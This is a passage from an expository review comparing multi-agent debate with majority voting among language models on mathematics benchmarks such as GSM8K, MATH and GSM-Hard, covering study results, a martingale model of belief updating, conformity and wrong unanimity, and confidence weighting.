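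Choosing among attempts can't help when they are all wrong. With 16 attempts per problem, GPT-5.2 got every attempt wrong on 13.3% of the AIME problems, while the tournament chose a wrong answer when a right one was available on only 1.3%. On harder problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, those figures were 57.0% and 1.1%.

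## How debate works and how it compares with voting

A vote uses only the models' final answers. In a debate, the models read one another's working, so they can arrive at an answer that none of them gave at first, which a vote can't do. But every exchange uses up replies that could have gone into a larger vote.

### The protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard version of debate, mostly using three copies of GPT-3.5. Each copy, or agent, first solves the problem alone. A program then pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer. All the agents reply at the same time, and the program repeats the exchange for a set number of rounds. By the end, the agents usually agree. If they don't, most later studies take a majority vote of their last answers.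 Despite the name, nobody tells the agents to take opposite sides, and there is no judge.

One of the problems describes a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and asks for the total number of gems. One agent set up a wrong equation and got 225. Another found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and correctly answered 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected the rubies to 140 but still took 35 off the emeralds, and answered 560. In the next round it wrote that it agreed with the other agent and gave 595. It never mentioned the emeralds, so it may have copied the answer without finding its mistake.

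Debate can also produce a correct answer that no model gave at first, whereas a vote can only choose among the initial answers. In another example, Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. After 40% of the download, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again. ChatGPT answered 120 minutes because it counted only the remaining 60% after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100 minutes, also wrong, but its solution mentioned that the download started from the beginning. ChatGPT then counted the full second download and got the right answer, 160 minutes.

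Later versions differ in what each agent reads. In fully connected debate, every agent reads all the other agents' replies. In sparse debate, an agent reads only some of them, such as those from its two neighbours in a ring, which shortens the prompts. In centralised debate, one agent collects the replies and writes an updated answer in each round.

### The early gains and the wrong baseline

Du and colleagues compared debate with a single answer, with one agent that reviewed its own answer, and with a vote among three agents:

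| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Single agent with self-review | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Vote of three | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Debate among three | 81.8% | 85.0% |

These results made debate popular, but each column is based on only 100 problems. On GSM8K, debate solved four more problems than voting, a difference within the margin of error. The arithmetic gain is harder to attribute to chance.

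A single agent is the wrong baseline because debate uses many more samples. Three agents that answer once and then exchange solutions twice produce nine replies. Since a vote among nine independent replies would also beat a single answer, a gain over one agent does not show that the discussion helped. Even the vote of three had fewer replies to work with than the debate did. (Papers count rounds differently. Some call the first answers round one, so "three agents, two rounds" can mean six replies or nine.)

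Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-3.5, but used all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They also used as many replies for voting as for debate. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

| Total replies | Vote | Debate among three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Adding six replies to a vote of three raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while using them for debate raised it by only half a point. With nine replies in total, voting solved about 69 more problems than debate. Huang and colleagues concluded that debate is another way of making several answers consistent, in which the model does the voting instead of a program that counts.

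### Five agents, three kinds of debate

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting using five agents and newer open models, on 100 arithmetic questions and 300 GSM8K problems. "Rounds" here means exchanges after the first answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 81.4% | 87.1% | 73.2% | 73.9% |
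| Vote of five | 99.0% | 94.0% | 89.0% | 87.3% |
| Fully connected, two rounds | 76.0% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Fully connected, five rounds | 67.0% | 83.3% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Sparse, two rounds | 84.0% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 81.3% |
| Centralised, two rounds | 43.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 64.0% |

Voting scored higher than debate in every column and used far fewer replies. The vote used five replies, while fully connected debate used 15 for two rounds and 30 for five. More rounds usually lowered debate's accuracy, although Llama's arithmetic improved slightly. Debate came much closer to voting with a larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 94.0% on GSM8K after two fully connected rounds and 94.3% by vote. With three GPT-4 agents, both methods got nearly all the arithmetic right.

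Some of debate's deficit in the table may have little to do with the discussion. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5 7B alone was right 87.1% of the time, while its debating agents averaged 77.4% after the first exchange and 72.7% after the second. But a vote among the agents after the second exchange was right 88.7% of the time. If the agents had mostly talked one another into the same wrong answers, the vote could not have raised accuracy so much. Many replies probably failed independently, perhaps because they hit the 512-token limit or gave the answer in a form the grading program could not read.

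### Measurement errors in both directions

The program that extracts the final answer can decide which method wins. Choi and colleagues graded Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K with an extraction method from earlier debate research and with their own, which relied on asking agents to put the answer in a fixed format:

| Extraction method | Single agent | Vote of five | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 66.2% | 67.0% | 75.3% |
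| Fixed format | 87.1% | 94.0% | 88.7% |

Debate beat voting by 8 points with the earlier method but lost by 5 points with the fixed format. Some of the early gains may therefore have come from agents writing their answers more readably the second time.

A different fault can make debate look worse than it is. Each agent has to read the other agents' solutions as well as the problem, and when those solutions are long, the text can exceed what the model can process. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) found in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* that this had happened in their experiments without any warning. Fixing it turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

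Their corrected results are probably the best test of debate at equal numbers of replies. They ran 23 open models from eleven developers on 100 problems per task, and compared debate, in which three agents each answered three times, with a vote among nine independent answers. On GSM8K, average accuracy was 87.9% for one answer, 91.2% for debate and 91.0% for the vote. On arithmetic, it was 91.2% for one answer, 91.5% for debate and 90.6% for the vote. Neither difference between debate and voting is distinguishable from zero.

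The two methods generated about the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents read one another's solutions. In a separate test with teams of different models, accuracy across four tasks rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and did not improve with further rounds. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), another study with equal budgets, found that debate had a slight average advantage after many wins and losses cancelled out.

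### Broader tests

In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) argued that weak baselines and narrow benchmarks had exaggerated the case for debate. Researchers often compared a new method only with asking a model directly for the answer, and different papers used different test sets. Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, using about six replies per question.

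The earlier gains were reproducible. With GPT-4o-mini, debate beat a plain prompt in 34 of 45 comparisons. But none of the five methods significantly beat a single agent asked to think step by step in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

Debate did better in mathematics than in most other subjects. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 75.4% with the original debate protocol and 74.0% with voting. On GSM8K, it scored 94.9% with debate and 95.7% with voting. Across the four models and two mathematics sets, voting beat the original debate protocol in six of eight comparisons.

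One of the two exceptions looks unreliable. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3% on GSM8K by debate and 83.2% by vote, but a single step-by-step answer scored 92.1%. Voting among such answers should not normally lower the score by nine points. The voting runs also used a step-by-step prompt, while the debates did not, but when Zhang and colleagues added that prompt to GPT-4o-mini's debates, its mathematics scores barely changed.

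*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. The tests used 500 problems from MATH and 500 from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The single agent reasoned step by step, voting used five answers, and debate used three agents and at least six replies.

| Model | MATH: single | MATH: vote | MATH: debate | GSM-Hard: single | GSM-Hard: vote | GSM-Hard: debate |
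|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| InternLM3 8B | 77.2% | 77.6% | 77.5% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 81.4% | 78.6% | 57.0% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.8% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.6% | 80.6% | 81.4% | 57.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |

On MATH, debate beat the single agent with all five models, though by only 0.2 or 0.3 points with two of them. It also beat voting in six of the ten comparisons, but never by more than 1.8 points (nine problems). Averaged over all ten, debate and voting were practically tied at 64.4% and 64.3%, and voting used fewer replies.

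A more combative form of debate, in which one of two agents had to oppose the other, did worse. Qwen2.5 7B scored 40.6% on MATH this way, compared with 75.0% when it answered directly. Stronger models lost much less, and some lost nothing. Extra rounds of ordinary debate did not reliably help. Extra agents may have helped a little. Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH went from 53.4% with two agents to 56.6% with six, but it rose and fell in between.

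Nearly all of these experiments used small or older models, partly because the strongest models make almost no errors on GSM8K for debate to fix. There is much less evidence on reasoning models. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested one small reasoning model, Qwen3 8B, whose agents changed their answers only 2% to 6% of the time during debate, compared with 42% to 90% for other models of about that size. On GSM-Hard, debate used 22,346 tokens per problem, compared with 1,811 for a single agent. If agents rarely change their answers, most of that extra text can't affect the result.

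### Why exchanging answers may not help on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. In their model, an agent has a weight for each possible answer and gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If $\alpha^{(k)}$ is the weight on answer $k$ and answer 1 is right, the agent's belief in the right answer is

$$p=\frac{\alpha^{(1)}}{\alpha^{(1)}+\alpha^{(2)}+\cdots+\alpha^{(K)}}.$$

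Whenever the agent reads an answer, it adds 1 to that answer's weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compares this to adding a coloured ball to an urn.

The smallest case has two possible answers and one peer. Suppose an agent puts a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so it believes the right answer at 0.6. It reads an answer from a peer with the same belief. With probability 0.6 the peer is right, and the agent's weights become 4 and 2. With probability 0.4 the peer is wrong, and they become 3 and 3. The agent's expected belief is then

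$$0.6\times\frac{4}{6}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}=0.4+0.2=0.6.$$

The agent becomes more confident in the right answer after some exchanges and less confident after others, but on average its confidence does not change.

The general proof works the same way. Let the agent's total weight be $S$, and suppose it reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer equals its own, $p_{t-1}$. It expects $n\,p_{t-1}$ of those answers to be right, so its expected belief after round $t$ is

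$$\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid \text{earlier rounds}]=\frac{S\,p_{t-1}+n\,p_{t-1}}{S+n}=p_{t-1}.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is one example. The gambler may win or lose a lot, but playing more rounds does not make the game favourable.

The theorem concerns each agent's belief, and the group's vote can still become less accurate. Suppose five agents start with weights of 3 and 2. As in the earlier example, each is right 60% of the time and a vote among them is right 68.3% of the time. Now let every agent count all five answers, including its own. They all reach the same new belief, and the more of the first answers were right, the higher that belief is. Each agent is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote on their second answers is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five now depend on the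 same first answers. Adding five more independent answers would have raised the vote's accuracy to 73.3%.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that each agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This is true for identical agents in fully connected debate. It can fail in a ring, where only the agents next to one that gave the right answer become more confident in it. The failure may be small in practice. When Choi and colleagues ran each round of a sparse debate on logic questions five times, the average accuracy after the round was within 2.3 points of the accuracy before it. The large fall in Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on GSM8K after the first exchange fits the theorem less well, unless formatting or cut-off replies caused it.

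Real agents may also simply adopt the majority answer, rather than follow each answer in proportion to how many agents gave it. If three agents are each right 60% of the time and all switch to the majority's answer, each will then be right 64.8% of the time. A vote on their first answers would be exactly as accurate, so the improvement does not show that discussion helped. This could explain why debate so often beats a single agent but only ties with voting. It would also fit Ferreira and colleagues' finding that debate changed more wrong answers to right ones than the reverse.

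Most importantly, the model omits that real agents read arguments as well as answers. In the model, a peer that writes "160" has the same influence whether or not it gives a reason. But ChatGPT found the right download time by using a fact from a solution whose final answer was wrong, which would be impossible under a rule that only counts answers.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, extended the model to allow for this. After each exchange, an agent adds a fixed amount of weight $m$ based on its own judgment of the arguments, in addition to the weight it adds for its peers' answers. Let $\delta$ be the part of $m$ that it is expected to put on the right answer, minus $m\,p_{t-1}$, the part that would go there if the agent merely repeated its existing belief. Under the same condition as before,

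$$\mathbb{E}[p_t\mid \text{earlier rounds}]=p_{t-1}+\frac{\delta}{S+m+wn},$$

where $w$ is the weight the agent gives to each answer it reads. If $\delta$ is zero, this is the original theorem.

Suppose the agent adds only one unit of weight for its judgment and puts 0.8 of it on the right answer on average. Then $\delta=0.8-0.6=0.2$, and the agent's expected belief rises from 0.6 to $0.6+0.2/7\approx 0.63$. If it puts only 0.4 on the right answer, because the wrong argument is more persuasive, its expected belief falls to about 0.57. The effect shrinks each round because the agent's total weight grows, so each new argument counts for less. This agrees with the finding that most of the benefit comes from the first exchange.

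*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes another theory, which is compatible with the martingale result although the two seem to conflict. It predicts that agents will be more accurate in the next round if one of the answers in the current round strongly supports the right idea than if none does. The smallest case has this property too, since the agent's belief becomes 0.67 after it reads a right answer and 0.5 after it reads a wrong one. The theory compares rounds that contain a strongly supporting answer with rounds that don't, whereas the martingale theorem averages over both.

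Whether debate corrects mistakes therefore depends largely on the sign of $\delta$, which can vary from problem to problem. It is probably positive when one agent has made a slip that another's working exposes, but it may well be zero or negative when all the agents accept the same wrong argument.

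## What debate does to errors the agents share

Two groups of agents can be equally accurate and still fail in different ways. When two agents agree on a wrong answer and a third disagrees, the disagreement gives a reader some reason to check. Wrong unanimity, where all the agents end on the same wrong answer, gives no such warning. It is a confident error of the whole group in the sense that all the attempts agree. A group's average accuracy does not show how often this happens.

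### Four possible changes

After reading the other agents' responses, an agent can keep a right answer, abandon a right answer, correct a wrong one or stay wrong. An agent that stays wrong may switch to a different wrong answer, which leaves its own accuracy unchanged but can give that answer a majority.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, counted how often agents changed their answers during debate, using groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Across three sets of questions, including GSM8K, most wrong answers stayed wrong, and agents changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others shared it. Promising the agents a reward for correct answers did not reliably help, and sometimes they abandoned more right answers than they did without it.

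Counts like these depend partly on how many answers were right to begin with, as they do when a model reviews its own work. Agents also change their answers when they have read nothing new. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of GPT-4o multiple-choice questions from many subjects. On questions where the copies disagreed, they changed their answers 37% of the time when asked to reconsider alone.

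Among the answers that agents kept after reconsidering alone, 29% changed to a peer's answer once the agent saw its peers' answers. These switches included 349 from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong and 316 from one wrong answer to another. When the agents also read one another's reasoning, the group's vote was as accurate as it had been after they reconsidered alone, with 107 questions newly right and 107 newly wrong.

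### Two agents with the same mistake

Suppose three agents are counting the ways to split six people into three pairs. Two of them choose a pair from the six people (15 ways), a pair from the remaining four (6 ways) and the last pair (1 way), and multiply to get 90. The third agent starts with one person, who has five possible partners, then takes one of the four people left, who has three, and gets 5 × 3 = 15. The correct answer is 15. The first method counts each split six times, once for each order in which the three pairs can be chosen.

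A vote gives 90. In a debate, the two agents that answered 90 might read the solution with 15, test their own method on four people, and find that it gives 6 ways when there are only 3. All three agents would then answer 15. But the third agent might instead read two solutions that reach 90 by the same route, find every multiplication correct, and conclude that it had forgotten to count something. It would then switch to 90, and a reader would no longer see any disagreement.

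The effect on a whole set of problems is easiest to see with invented numbers:

| First answers | Problems |
|---|---|
| All three agents right | 60 |
| Two right, one wrong | 20 |
| Two share a wrong answer, one right | 15 |
| All three share a wrong answer | 5 |

Before the debate, the three agents agree on 65 problems and are wrong on 5 of them, or 8%. They split on the other 35, which include 15 of the 20 problems that a majority vote gets wrong, so a reader could find most of the errors by checking the split problems. If every lone agent then joins the other two, the vote is still right on 80 problems, but the agents agree on all 100. Unanimous answers are now wrong 20% of the time, and there are no split problems to show the reader which answers to check.

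Switching to the majority's answer may still have been reasonable for each lone agent. The majority was right on 20 of the 35 split problems, so an agent given only the votes would be right more often if it switched. It would have to evaluate the arguments to identify the other 15, where the majority was wrong.

### More agreement, hardly more accuracy

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how far real debates go in this direction. They ran three copies of each of three open models, with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, on 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety, of which 1,700 had a reference answer. The copies first answered alone, then debated for three rounds, or for twelve on a subset of 600 questions. In a control condition called reflection, the same copies revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one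 another's replies.

| Model | Accuracy: debate minus first vote | Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | Independent voters after 12 rounds of debate | Independent voters after 12 rounds of reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points | 1.02 | 2.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points | 1.07 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points | 1.02 | 1.77 |

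The gain for Llama is within the margin of error. The Llama agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 11.8% of questions after reflection and 19.2% after debate. For Qwen, that share rose from 6.6% to 9.8%.

The accuracy and unanimity figures exclude every question with a numeric answer, including all the GSM8K and MATH-500 problems. The remaining questions have fixed options, and many are about things like whether a model should refuse a request, so these results are only indirect evidence about mathematics. The most relevant group covers knowledge and reasoning, and still contains some multiple-choice mathematics. In that group, Qwen's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 88.9%, while Llama's fell from 75.7% to 71.6%. Llama's wrong unanimity was 22.9% after debate, compared with 11.0% after reflection.

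Wrong unanimity rose partly because debate produces more agreement, whether right or wrong. When the first answers split two to one, debating agents became unanimous 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as reflecting ones. They settled on the first majority's answer in 73% to 83% of these cases. For Qwen, that share was 76% whether the group ended up right or wrong, so overturning the majority was no more likely to lead to an error than keeping it.

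Disagreement between agents can warn of an error, and debate most clearly removed that warning when the initial majority was wrong. In those cases, debate ended with all agents agreeing on the majority's wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication.

The figures for independent voters come from the formula for correlated voters and cover only the questions in the twelve-round runs on which the agents first disagreed. By the last round, 94% to 99% of the debating groups that started out split were unanimous, compared with 35% to 37% of the reflecting groups. Agents that give the same answer are right or wrong together, so the debating groups' figure is almost certain to be close to one. Over all the questions with a reference answer, three debating agents were equivalent to 1.07 independent voters after three rounds,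 and three reflecting agents to between 1.27 and 1.62. The difference between debate and reflection is smaller over this full set because agents that never communicate still tend to fail on the same hard questions.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

A debating agent usually explains why it changed its answer. To find out whether the explanation came before the decision, Batra and colleagues took replies in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and made the agent answer immediately after reading its peers' replies. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the one the agent had given after reasoning. This test also left out numeric questions.

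| Model | Already settled in debate | Already settled in reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

About half or more of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the agent wrote anything. With Qwen, the difference between debate and reflection remained when the researchers inserted neutral filler before the forced answer. It almost disappeared when they inserted reasoning about an unrelated question, mostly because the figure for reflection rose, which is harder to interpret.

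A good argument can convince an agent immediately, so an early decision doesn't prove that the agent copied blindly. In another test with Qwen, seeing only the peers' final answers multiplied the odds of the agent choosing a peer's answer over its own by about 1.8. Seeing only their reasoning, with the line stating the final answer removed, multiplied those odds by about 3.7. The agents evidently responded to arguments, although reasoning often reveals the answer even without that line. The explanation an agent writes after deciding is still poor evidence that it checked anything.

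The way a peer's text was labeled also had a strong effect. Presenting the same text as the agent's own previous reply multiplied the odds that the agent gave the answer in it by between 2.1 and 3.7, depending on the model. Describing a peer as having a strong record on similar questions, rather than a poor one, multiplied the odds by between 1.8 and 6.7. The researchers had assigned these records, so a description unrelated to an argument's quality could make a wrong argument more influential.

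### Debate on GSM-Hard

*The Cost of Consensus* provides more direct evidence on mathematics. It tested ten copies of a model on problems from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. Each copy answered three times. In the last two rounds, it also read the other nine copies' shortened solutions, answers and stated confidence. In a control condition, each copy revised its answer alone. The last two columns show what happened to individual agents' answers during debate.

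| Model | Single answer | Vote after revising alone | Vote after debate | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% | 70.0% | 10.7% |

Revising alone did at least as well as debate for every model, so the large gains over a single answer are not good evidence for debate. The first prompt also allowed only four lines of working. When a single Llama agent was given more room and asked to check its work, it scored 40.0%, slightly above the debate among ten agents.

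Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers in the last round. Its agents agreed less after debate than after revising alone (the average share that gave the most common answer was 42%, compared with 55%), so they weren't giving in to a majority. They also scored only 31.3% when the researchers replaced the peers' solutions with solutions to unrelated problems. Other agents' text seems to have disrupted this model's calculations, whether or not the text was relevant.

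In 100 cases, Ministral found the right answer by revising alone but not by debate. In 96 of these cases, at least one debating agent had started with the right answer. In 56, more than half of the agents had, so a majority vote on the first answers would have been right.

Qwen2.5 7B comes closer to the example with the pairs. Its agents abandoned right answers only slightly more often in debate than when revising alone (6.9% against 6.2%), but they agreed with each other more in debate. By the last round, at least one agent had the right answer on 64.5% of problems with debate and 70.3% without it.

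A smaller test with the 32-billion-parameter version showed the same effect more strongly. After debate, the vote was wrong on 41.4% of problems, and on nearly all of these (40.1% of all problems) no agent ended with the right answer. When the agents revised alone, the vote was wrong on 37.0% of problems, and no agent ended with the right answer on 30.0%. A better method of choosing among the agents' answers could therefore have corrected almost none of the wrong votes after debate.

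The study also reports "sycophancy" rates of 73% for the smaller Qwen model and 95% for the larger one. These rates are less informative than they sound because the measure seems to count every agent whose answer matched the most common one among its peers, including agents that held that answer from the start.

Stated confidence was little help in finding the errors. After debate, the Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral agents both reported an average confidence of 98%, but Qwen was right 56% of the time and Ministral 14%. Confidence was just as high when the agents revised alone, so debate did not cause the overconfidence. But debate did narrow the difference in confidence between right and wrong agents, from 3.4 points to 2.4 for Qwen and from 5.9 to 1.9 for Ministral.

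Other results in mathematics are less one-sided. In the GSM8K tests by Wynn and colleagues, six of ten groups became more accurate after debate and four became less accurate. Two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 82.6% by vote before debate to 75.8% after it. One GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents rose from 88.4% to 92.8%, still slightly below the 93.2% that GPT-4o-mini scored by itself. Debate in that group may have mainly raised the weaker agents to the level of the strongest.

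Debate can also make models worse at checking a finished solution. In *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), groups of three small models judged whether solutions were correct and criticized one another's verdicts for up to five rounds. Accuracy fell in every configuration, even though the models could compare each solution with a reference answer.

### When no agent has the right answer

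Debates may fail more often because agents reinforce one another's mistakes than because a lone right agent gives in to a wrong majority. Li and colleagues sorted 100 failed debates from M3MAD-Bench by hand. In 65, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, a right answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it. The remaining 18 include both debates in which a right agent gave in and those that broke down through repetition or formatting problems. The benchmark also covers subjects such as medicine and science, so the proportions in mathematics may differ. The sample includes only failed debates, so it can't show how many shared mistakes debate corrected.

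The GPT-4o experiments suggest why shared mistakes are so hard to remove. Of the agents that started out wrong and stayed with their answer when they reconsidered alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues then used the answer key to control how many of an agent's four peers were right, with 250 questions for each condition:

| Right peers out of four | Agent right after reading them |
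|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One right peer among three wrong ones helped a little, but most of the improvement came when the right answer had at least as much support as the wrong ones. If mathematical debates work the same way, debate will tend to correct an isolated mistake but leave one that most of the agents share. Voting has the same weakness. Debate could do better than voting if agents regularly accepted a good argument over the majority's answer, but in this test they rarely did.

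Stronger models from different developers can still all agree on a wrong answer after debate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, ran debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B on multiple-choice questions in eight subjects, including mathematics. Voting after debate was more accurate than voting without it, but 23.9% of the questions on which the models first disagreed ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer.

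In many of these cases, the models' stated probabilities showed uncertainty that their final answers did not. Each model had assigned a probability to every option, and the researchers averaged these across the three models. They used questions with known answers to set a cut-off so that the options above it would include the right answer about 95% of the time. If more than one option passed the cut-off, a person would have to decide. This would have flagged 82% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers, and simpler thresholds on the same probabilities did about as well. For the other 106 or so, the probabilities gave no warning.

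## Changes to debate that make it correct more errors

Ordinary debate gives right and wrong answers the same pull, so it tends to leave average accuracy where it was. In the smallest example of Choi and colleagues' model, where an agent starts with weights of 3 and 2 and reads one peer's answer, its expected belief in the right answer stays at 0.6. If a right answer added 2 to the agent's weight and a wrong one still added 1, the expected belief would rise to

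$$0.6\times\frac{5}{7}+0.4\times\frac{3}{6}\approx 0.63.$$

If wrong answers added 2 and right ones added 1, it would fall to 0.57. Researchers have tried several ways to give right answers more influence or to start the debate with more of them. Most of these changes improve on ordinary debate, but few of the tests compare them with a vote over as many replies as the debate uses.

### When theory favours debate

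Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* that debate can beat a vote on the agents' first answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* sets out the conditions. Each reply must depend only on an underlying idea about the problem, such as "the order of the pairs doesn't matter", and at least one agent must start with a reply that fits the true idea better than it fits any other. The theorem also needs some milder technical conditions.

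In this model, an agent weighs each idea $\theta$ by multiplying its initial plausibility by how well it explains the problem $x$ and all the replies $z_1,\dots,z_n$:

$$\text{weight of }\theta \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta).$$

Suppose two ideas, one true and one false, start out equally plausible. One agent's right solution is nine times as likely under the true idea as under the false one, and two other agents' wrong solutions are each twice as likely under the false idea. The odds are then 9 to 4 in favour of the true idea, so the agents lean towards the right answer even though a vote would reject it. If the two wrong solutions were each four times as likely under the false idea, the odds would be 16 to 9 in favour of the false idea.

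The two theories differ in whether they assume symmetry. In Choi and colleagues' model, agents match their peers' average belief and every answer counts equally, whereas in Hu and colleagues' model, one reply can carry more evidence than two others together. But this second model treats the replies as separate evidence, so a mistake that two agents share counts twice. If every agent starts with the same mistake, no reply supports the correct answer and the theorem doesn't apply.

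### Different models and different starting answers

One way to get a right answer into the debate is to use models that fail on different problems. Zhang and colleagues had a program pick GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B at random each time an agent had to write. With the original debate protocol, they report a gain of 7.2% on MATH, but that is relative to the average of the two single-model debates. GPT-4o-mini did better without Llama:

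| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, Llama only | 88.3% | 57.3% |
| Debate, mixed | 94.6% | 71.1% |
| Debate, GPT-4o-mini only | 94.9% | 75.4% |
| Vote, GPT-4o-mini only | 95.7% | 74.0% |

Mixing the two models beat GPT-4o-mini alone on MATH in only one of four debate protocols, by 2 points. The mixture did well on problems that one of the two models could solve, but its accuracy stayed low on problems that both failed. Mixing may still be worthwhile for someone who doesn't know which model is better. Zhang and colleagues did not report a vote between the two models, so it is unclear how much of the benefit required discussion.

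Another method draws more varied answers from a single model. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, a program samples ten answers and starts the debate with five of them, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. If nine of the ten share a wrong answer and the tenth is right, a random five would include the right one half the time, while this selection always does. Across the study's question sets, the share of questions with at least one right starting answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B.

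A single correct agent would still face four wrong ones, and Hao and colleagues found that one correct peer among several wrong ones helps only a little. The selection can also turn a correct majority into a minority, for example by reducing seven correct answers out of ten to two out of five.

### Weighting answers by confidence

The same study trained agents to state their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take one another's confidence into account. With the confidence rescaled to a number $w$ between 0 and 1, and $z$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for stating it well is proportional to

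$$z\log w+(1-z)\log(1-w).$$

The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.30 at a confidence of 0.9 but only 0.69 at 0.5, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. A theorem in the study shows that if more confident answers are more often right, giving them more weight raises the expected belief in the right answer. But that condition concerns averages, and on a problem where the wrong agents are more confident, the same rule moves the group towards the wrong answer, as in the example where the belief fell to 0.57.

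These are the results on GSM8K:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 90.8% | 87.0% |
| Ordinary debate | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| Debate with diverse start | 92.0% | 86.3% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 91.0% | 88.2% |
| Debate with both | 93.2% | 89.0% |
| Diverse start, trained without the confidence reward | 89.3% | 89.1% |

The combined method beat the vote with both models, but it used 30 replies per problem while the vote used five. For Llama, training without the confidence reward worked just as well, so Llama's gain probably came from practice at choosing among answers. In Choi and colleagues' tests, a vote of five with the same Qwen model scored higher than anything in the table, though on a different sample of GSM8K.

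Without special training, a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three agents built on one model judge whether evidence supported a claim, and found that their confidence only weakly predicted whether they were right. Confidence was also a poor guide in the GSM-Hard debates in *The Cost of Consensus*.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* uses confidence to decide whether to debate. A leading agent answers first, and a program checks the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If they suggest low confidence, a second agent challenges the answer, and others may follow. Otherwise the answer stands. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this method scored 87.2% on MATH-500, compared with 86.4% for a vote of seven, and used about a fifth of the tokens.

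It is a good way to save computation, but confident errors are the ones most likely to escape the debate. Among answers with a token confidence of at least 0.99, 85.5% were right, so about one in seven was wrong. (Some of these may be grading faults. GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on MATH-500 but 79.8% on a set containing only the hardest MATH problems, which is an odd result.)

### Training models to debate

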